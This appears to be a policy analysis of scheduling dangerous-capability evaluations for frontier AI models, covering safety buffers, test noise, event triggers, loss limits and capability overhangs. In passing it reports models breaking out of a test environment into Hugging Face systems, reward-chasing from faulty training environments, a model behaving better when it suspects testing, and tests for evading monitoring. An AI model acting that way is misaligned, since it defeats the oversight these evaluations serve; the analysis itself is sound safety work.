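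Smaller training steps reduce m instead. A developer can split one large gain into two smaller ones by stopping halfway through a training run that would add 7 points, testing the model, and continuing only if the alarm doesn't go off. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) suggests that governments consider requiring incremental scaling when AI systems are approaching a danger threshold and past tests have underestimated them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that include speed limits on AI-driven AI development and rules for pacing the most advanced models.

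It is difficult to make the steps between tests small in dangerous capability and not just in some other quantity. For example, OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss would not have split the gain from GPT-4o to o1 into smaller steps, because the two models had the same loss. A developer also cannot split a true discontinuity. If it pauses training more often, it learns of the new skill sooner, but the model already has it.

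When gains are uneven, a fixed testing interval is adequate only if the safety buffer is wide enough and evaluators see weaker signs of the dangerous ability first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the appearance of these earlier signs as a premise of many arguments that a model is safe. The premise fails if the ability jumps past the whole buffer between two tests.

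### What noise and weak tests take from the buffer

The calculations so far assume perfect tests. Suppose instead that a model's measured score varies around its true level with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One test in twenty will then give a score at least 2.5 points too low. A developer that wants to be 95% confident in a result that doesn't trigger the alarm can therefore rely on only half of its 5-point buffer. Under steady growth, this shortens the safe interval from 4.3 months to 2.1.

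Under continuous testing, the same loss raises the chance of jumping past the usable buffer from 24% to 35% for the developer with large jumps, and from 0.3% to 4% for the one with small jumps. Noise increases the risk proportionally more when jumps are small, because the 5-point buffer had been large enough to contain nearly all of them.

Low measurement resolution has a similar effect. If a test can't distinguish a model's success rate from zero until the model is 2 points below the threshold, the effective buffer can't be larger than 2 points, even if the policy specifies a larger one. Testing the same model more often won't fix this if each assessment uses the same small number of attempts and the developer judges each assessment separately.

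Bova and colleagues study a different weakness, that a test suite may have few tests at some levels of danger. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests never raise false alarms, so the highest level any test detects is a lower bound on the true level. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate of k per level, and the AI model is well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is too low by about 1/k levels on average, or two levels when k is 0.5. If one of their levels were equal to one point on the scale used here, that error would take up two of the buffer's 5 points.

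In one of their examples, the threshold is at level 5 and k is 0.5 throughout. As models advance to level 10, the chance that the tests never reveal the crossing is a little under 10%. If evaluators run out of resources and k drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to 40%. Tests above the threshold can therefore be valuable unless the test at the threshold is perfect, because they give evaluators more chances to notice a crossing that earlier tests missed.

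But a developer that spent its whole testing budget on difficult tests would miss the trend below the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the models' current level and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that if companies release a few much stronger models instead of many slightly stronger ones, the tests provide less information about how danger grows with capability. The underestimate of danger can then suddenly become much larger, even past a danger threshold.

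If a trend break doubles steady growth from 14 to 28 points a year, the safe interval halves to 2.1 months. A developer that still tests every 4.3 months allows 10 points of growth between tests, twice the buffer, and misses half of all crossings.

### How engineers schedule inspections

Engineers face a related problem with machines that wear out gradually and also suffer sudden shocks. *An (s̲, s̄, S) optimal maintenance policy for systems subject to shocks* (Junca, 2014) models deterioration as a steady decline plus random jumps, much like the capability model above but in the opposite direction. The main difference is that engineers can repair a worn machine, whereas a developer can lock away or delete a dangerous model but can't remove the knowledge of how to build one.

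Caballé and Castro (2024), in *Assessment of the maintenance cost and analysis of availability measures*, calculate how often to inspect such a machine and how much wear to allow before replacing it. Setting the wear limit is like setting a buffer. Each inspection and each preventive replacement costs money. A breakdown costs more, and there is a further cost for every unit of time the machine then stands idle until the next inspection. In their example, the total cost is lowest with an inspection every 10 time units and replacement at a wear level of 14.

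That schedule is the cheapest, but it gives the machine only a 32% chance of running for the planned 50 time units without a failure, so it will probably break down at least once. This is reasonable if a breakdown means replacing a machine and losing some production. A developer that also minimised average cost could accept frequent crossings, unless the cost it assigned to them reflected the worst possible harm.

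In the machine-replacement model, a shock breaks a machine no matter how little it has worn, so replacing machines at a set level of wear can't prevent every breakdown. Replacing worn machines early still helps somewhat, because they receive shocks more often. In the AI model, jumps are limited in size, so a buffer can stop some of them.

The trade-off between inspections and exposure takes a simple form. Let c be the cost of one assessment, v the number of unseen crossings a year, and h the harm caused by each year of exposure. If v hardly changes with the interval, as with rare, large jumps, the yearly cost is approximately

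c / T + v × h × T / 2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest at

T = √(2c / (v × h))

Suppose an assessment costs $1 million, a model jumps past the buffer and crosses the threshold once in ten years, and a full year of exposure would cause $1 billion in harm. The best interval is then about 1.7 months. If the harm were four times as great, the interval would halve. These amounts are invented, and an average is a poor guide to catastrophes, but the formula shows that a shorter interval reduces only the harm from exposure after a jump. The developer needs a wider buffer or smaller steps to reduce v, the rate of such jumps.

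Engineers also vary the interval. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) schedules each inspection according to the number of defects found at the last one and how far they have grown. In an example from *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019), the best interval is 3.3 time units when all the parts are new and becomes very short when they are close to failure. Hillebrandt made a similar case for AI in the title of a 2023 post, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*.

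Under steady growth, basing the wait between tests on the model's distance from the threshold saves effort without adding risk. A developer whose model is 20 points below the threshold could wait 17 months, and one whose model is 6 points below could wait about five. With large jumps, the 17-month wait is no longer safe, because a single jump, averaging 7 points, has a 6% chance of covering all 20 points, and drift adds another 10 points over those 17 months.

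### The costs of frequent tests and wide buffers

More tests mean more false alarms. Suppose a model is really below the alarm level, but each test has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm by mistake. A developer that tests every three months has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With monthly tests the chance is 46%, and with weekly tests 93%. Requiring a second test to confirm the first would reduce false alarms, but it would delay the response to real ones and could lead the developer to dismiss them.

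False alarms can also make people less willing to act on true ones. Bova and colleagues list as a barrier to effective testing that staff under a deadline dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. The post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* criticises Anthropic for treating one of its alarm levels as a "yellow line" that would not necessarily require the response in its policy. The post accepts that the level may have been too low, but argues that Anthropic should then have raised it officially. A very wide buffer makes reluctance to act more likely, since staff will see the alarm go off long before anything dangerous happens.

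Thorough tests may not fit into a short interval. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations in which novices attempt the core steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants had up to eight weeks for their laboratory tasks. That would leave about two and a half months of a 4.3-month safe interval for everything else. A developer that tests monthly has to rely mostly on quicker tests.

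Money and access are also limited. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Larger tests also use more and more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would need information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each loses its value for testing once someone publishes it.

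Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, and every additional hacking test gives a model another opportunity to escape a badly secured test environment. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, nevertheless argues for outside tests during training, because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company before its release. Such tests would also divide a large training step into smaller ones, but the developer would need to secure the model and the test environment from the start of the run.

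A wide buffer requires less testing but causes more lost use. If the alarm triggers the full safeguards, the 27-point buffer from the earlier example would impose them about two years early on average. During that time, users with legitimate questions about biology or computer security would receive more refusals, and a developer that had promised to pause would lose two years to competitors that had not. The developer could reduce these losses by responding in stages, starting closer testing at the alarm and adding the full safeguards only nearer the threshold. But the first stage would protect against a jump only if the developer could put the full safeguards in place before anyone misused the model.

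## Should a change of training method trigger a test?

A developer can split a large gain into smaller steps only if it knows that the gain may be coming. A fixed testing schedule doesn't provide that warning, but some causes of large gains are visible in advance. An event-triggered assessment is a dangerous capability evaluation that is due when a specified event happens, such as a switch to a new training method, rather than after a fixed interval.

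### Events a developer could watch for

The table lists six workable triggers in roughly the order in which they would fire for a new model.

| Event | Who can see it | How early |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | The developer's researchers | Once small experiments work, before a large model uses it |
| New model size class | Staff who plan the training run | Before pretraining |
| Unexpected fall in pretraining loss | The developer, and outsiders if it shares the figures | During pretraining |
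| New kind of training environment | Staff who run reinforcement learning | Before the model trains in it |
| General index above its forecast | The developer, and after release anyone with access | Once the model can answer test questions |
| First internal use | The developer, and any assessor working inside the company | Late in training or just after it |

A new training method, model size or environment may cause a gain in capability, so a trigger based on one of these can prompt a test before the gain exists. But it doesn't indicate how large the gain will be, and many new methods achieve little. Loss and index scores are better evidence because they measure an actual gain, but they can only prompt a test after the gain has occurred. A trigger based on first internal use prompts a test when the model can first do harm inside the company, whatever its scores are.

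In reinforcement learning, a training environment is a set of tasks and a program that scores the model's attempts. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心, so it could not run a full evaluation for each new one. A more practical trigger would be the first environment of a new kind, such as one that rewards a model for breaking into computers. A single badly designed reward can also make a model more inclined to chase scores, and some recent alignment incidents at Anthropic involved faulty environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method works on the largest models, assessors could use it to decide which environments should trigger a test, though it was designed for misaligned traits, not dangerous skills.

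Developers can notice an unexpected fall in loss by comparing a model only with their earlier models. A loss limit shared across companies would be harder to apply because, as Mowshowitz notes, companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare.

An index trigger needs a forecast and a margin for error. If index scores have a standard error of 2 points and the trigger fires when a model scores at least 4 points above its forecast, a model exactly on the trend would set it off about 2% of the time. A model that is really 6 points ahead, about the size of DeepSeek's gain from V3 to R1, would set it off 84% of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead only 31% of the time. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that an index of this type can be estimated from any subset of its benchmarks, so the developer could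 run a few quick tests partway through reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually have to wait for the release, although Epoch AI and METR tested Claude Mythos Preview beforehand, according to the companion page *Epoch AI*.

A move to a larger size class is the easiest event to define, because the developer has to choose the number of parameters before pretraining begins. Outsiders might see signs of it if companies had to disclose how they use their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular disclosures verified by an independent auditor. Their example divides a company's computing between serving customers, safeguards, research on capabilities, other research and idle time. This breakdown could reveal a sharp rise in computing used for capabilities research, but it would not change if a company moved half of that computing from pretraining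 to reinforcement learning.

Testing at first internal use matters more as the gap between internal and public models widens. In early December 2026, Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had an AECI score of 179.4. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had an internal model at 181.8 in September and one at 186.3 in November, which it was already using internally. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, the November model was about six months ahead of Fable 5.2. A rule requiring tests only before public release would not yet have covered it.

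### What existing rules react to

OpenAI's 2023 framework had the clearest trigger of this kind. OpenAI promised a test after any "major algorithmic breakthrough", as well as at every doubling of effective compute. The framework did not define "major", so staff had to decide whether a breakthrough counted before they knew what it would do to a large model.

The framework that replaced it in April 2025 is organised around new models and unexpectedly large gains. It covers a breakthrough that leads to a new frontier model, but usually not until there is a model to release or a gain to measure, whereas under the old clause the breakthrough alone triggered a test.

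Anthropic's current criteria also depend on results, since they are either a "significantly more capable" release or an internal model with significantly greater risks. Google comes closest to using size as a trigger, because it considers a model's size, among other facts, when deciding whether a later version needs a full assessment.

Laws mostly use compute, mainly to decide which models they cover. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Caputo expected this presumption to matter more in practice than evaluations or Commission decisions, because it gives regulators with limited staff a definite cut-off. He also doubted that it would capture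 the source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretched the Act's wording on training compute quite far.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments for complying with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign it choose trigger points for lighter evaluations during a model's life and justify them in their safety frameworks. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access and similar conditions. A company could also make a change of training method a trigger point, but the Code does not require it to.

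President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure. California also counts compute from later reinforcement learning, but that stage added only about 5% to DeepSeek's total, so counting it may not solve the problem with reasoning models. Most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, and that Kaplan thinks a company could in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run.

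Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed federal legislation that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model and each time they start using one internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Government agencies or organisations they license would also test the models. The two triggers don't depend on compute or training method, so they would cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. The assessment at the start of training would have to rest on forecasts and results from smaller models, because there would be no finished model to test.

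### Loss as a common limit

Late in 2026 the debate moved from when to test to when to stop. Pachocki proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements. A trigger for testing would rely on the same measurements, but the limits would have a stronger effect because developers would stop at each one until they could monitor their models well enough.

He argues for loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and may warn of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage he regards as potentially risky. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties he acknowledged. Loss is hard to compare between companies, is detached from evaluations that people can act on, does not reflect advances outside pretraining,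 and has an unknown floor.

Kaplan replied that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, as with GPT-4o and o1. It is also easy to manipulate, and a limit based on it could push companies towards training methods that may be less safe.

A developer under such a limit would want its loss to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give every correct Z a probability of zero.

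In a subtler version, a developer could make its model give a probability of one in a billion to one token in every thousand. Each of those tokens would then have a loss of about 20.7, which would raise the average loss by roughly 0.02. On OpenAI's scale, that would hide almost a year of progress at the pace before 2026. Ordinary choices can have a similar effect, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or training the model to do something other than predict the next token.

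Kaplan argues that this manipulation would cost a company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. To look weak on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could catch the lie more easily. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could also catch crude manipulation of loss by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure what would count as cheating if a company changed its training objective for an ordinary reason. The incentive to manipulate loss should be weaker with a trigger, because a developer that sets it off only has to run a test, rather than stop a training run.

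Kaplan's third argument is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies could take a smaller model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary next-token training into that stage. As evidence that this could be less safe, he published the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that went into post-training together. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

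That is weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may have made it behave better. Lower loss carries a risk too, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, where people could monitor it. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors would improve as well. Whichever effect is larger, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage gains in the stage that loss can't measure, so a loss trigger would be least useful while the limit was in force.

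According to 机器之心, Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a general index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring inside the company, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Larsen and colleagues consider a loss limit a useful first step that others could amend, even if it is incomplete. Pachocki's wording includes "other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they look. It is unclear how much a low score on one measure should count when another is high.

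### A pause after training

Amodei used a different starting point, the end of training. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic describes this as an experiment. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

The wait is mainly meant to slow a cycle in which each AI model helps to build the next, but it also leaves time for tests. Fourteen days is enough for automated evaluations and some expert work, and is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic set aside to review Mythos Preview's alignment before internal use. It is far too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which would just fit into a 60-day wait. The restriction applies only to capabilities research, so staff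 could still use an untested model for other work during the wait.

Lifland estimated the effects of these waits with a model of how AI research might become automated. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last estimate is slightly too low.

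In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer of a 14-day wait absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. This is a serious objection to the wait as a way of slowing AI down. The wait's value as a testing rule depends on what Anthropic learns in the 14 days and whether it would extend them after a bad result.

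### Progress that builds up behind a cap

A limit on capability can cause a later jump. If a company may not train a better model but its researchers keep finding better methods, the unused methods accumulate, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. When the company relaxes or breaks the limit, it can apply them all at once and return close to its original trend. Someone could also leak or steal the methods before then, which would speed up other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic had similarly pointed out that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train.

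Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a six-month cap would leave a 2.4-fold gain in effective compute unused, and a one-year cap would leave a sixfold gain, as large as the whole buffer in Anthropic's and Google's original policies. If the company also bought more chips during the cap, the jump when it ended could be larger still. OpenAI's sudden fall in loss in 2026 would be an unplanned example of such a jump if gw is right that two years of delayed research arrived together.

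Larsen and colleagues do not conclude that limits are a bad idea, because a delay gives more time for safety work. They think an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs that extra time. Pachocki's proposal would create less of an overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep improving their post-training. Nearly every way of slowing down creates some overhang, including waiting periods, which delay the use of a finished model. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a rule that also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

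The end of a cap should trigger a test. A company that had accumulated a sixfold gain could raise its limit in two steps of about 2.4-fold each, with a full round of tests in between. A testing interval based on the months since the last release would be the same here as for ordinary progress, even though the next model would incorporate a year of previously unused research.

### Which triggers would have caught o1?

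OpenAI's o1 is a useful test case because so much of its gain came from a new method. The table compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, whose gain seems to have come from a different mix of causes.

| Event | o1, 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | Yes, before its reinforcement learning began | None announced |
| New model size class | No sign of one | Yes, before pretraining |
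| Unexpected fall in loss | No, same loss as GPT-4o | Borderline |
| New kind of training environment | Probably, before its reinforcement learning began | Not known |
| General index above its forecast | Yes, perhaps during reinforcement learning | Yes, late in training or just after it |
| First internal use | Yes, before release | Yes, six weeks before the announcement |

For o1, a method trigger would have fired first, at the latest when OpenAI began the training run behind o1-preview. OpenAI's clause on algorithmic breakthroughs was still in force, so the company only had to decide that reasoning RL qualified. Whether the environment trigger fired would have depended on how it was defined, because models had already trained on mathematics and programming problems. The change was in how much they reasoned before answering.

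An index trigger would have come later but been harder to dispute. o1-mini scored about 4.6 points above the trend for the best public models, just enough to set off the example's 4-point trigger. The gain would have stood out far more against OpenAI's own record of about 2 points a year. OpenAI could have seen it as soon as an unfinished version was able to take the tests, while the public saw it in September 2024.

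Since OpenAI tested o1-preview before release, triggers would mainly have brought those tests forward. Earlier testing would probably have made little difference, because the model's Medium rating required no stronger safeguards. It would have mattered if the same gain had started just below the High level.

A rule requiring a test after a new training method might have missed Mythos Preview, since Anthropic announced no such method, and a rule based on size would probably have missed o1. A rule based on loss would have been little help with either. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. At that pace it would have reached about 0.258 by April 2026, and Mythos Preview's loss was only slightly lower, at 0.250. Loss would have been a much better trigger for OpenAI's latest models. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, almost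 0.09 lower than if loss had kept falling from GPT-4o's level at the pre-2026 pace.

### How a list of events can fail

Developers constantly change their methods, usually in small steps. Suppose the buffer is 5 points, and any change expected to add at least 2 points requires a test. A company makes ten changes between two models, each worth 0.6 points. None triggers a test, but together they add 6 points and exceed the buffer. The company could instead add up the estimated gains since its last full evaluation and test when the total reaches 2 points. Those estimates would come from small experiments, which could underestimate a training recipe that improves slowly at first but can eventually reach high performance, like some that Khatri and colleagues compared.

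Developers also write the triggers and decide whether they have been met. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety frameworks as guidelines in which developers set out how and when they will assess their models. A company in a close race with a competitor has a reason to decide that its latest breakthrough is not "major" or that its new model is not "significantly" better. Events that need little interpretation, such as the start of a training run or first internal use, are harder to explain away. So is a numerical trigger, if the company publishes its forecast before it trains the model.

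Outside assessors can reduce this conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. They could learn of a new method while it is still experimental, and could test internal models that the public doesn't know about. But they depend on the company for that access, and may not be free to publish everything they learn, as METR's experience with Anthropic's forecasts showed. Evaluators at these two companies also don't help with a third that has made no such commitment. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, on three proposals that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented to employees, stresses how difficult it will be to get all the leading developers to agree on an approach.

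A harder problem is that a list of triggers can't include training methods that haven't been invented yet. The previous section's example shows how much this matters. The developer with one large jump a year had a 24% chance of jumping past its whole buffer, however often it tested its finished models. Suppose triggers let it recognise some of those jumps in advance and test during the training run, stopping if a test sets off the alarm. If the model gains the same amount between one test and the next, the chance falls as follows.

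| Share of large jumps recognised in advance | One test, halfway through | Three tests, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% |
| Half | 18% | 14% |
| Three quarters | 15% | 8% |
| All | 12% | 3% |

With three tests and three quarters of the jumps recognised, about three quarters of the remaining risk comes from the unrecognised jumps. Adding events to the list of triggers would then help more than adding a fourth test. The table's figures are also optimistic about the tests, because capability may not rise evenly during a run. A skill that stays near zero for most of reinforcement learning and then climbs quickly could still cross the buffer between two tests.

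Triggers based on results solve part of the problem, since a general index can rise above its forecast whatever the cause. They would still miss a method that improved one hazardous skill and little else. A fixed interval is the final safeguard, because a test after three months doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. It also catches small changes that build up without setting off any trigger.

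A sensible rule would therefore require a test at a fixed interval or after a listed event, whichever comes first. To keep the cost down, a new method or environment could trigger quick automated tests, followed by a full evaluation if the results are unexpected. A new size class, an index well above its forecast or the first internal use of a stronger model could trigger a full evaluation directly. The quick tests should not reset the interval between full evaluations. Otherwise, a developer that changed its methods every month could put off a full evaluation indefinitely.
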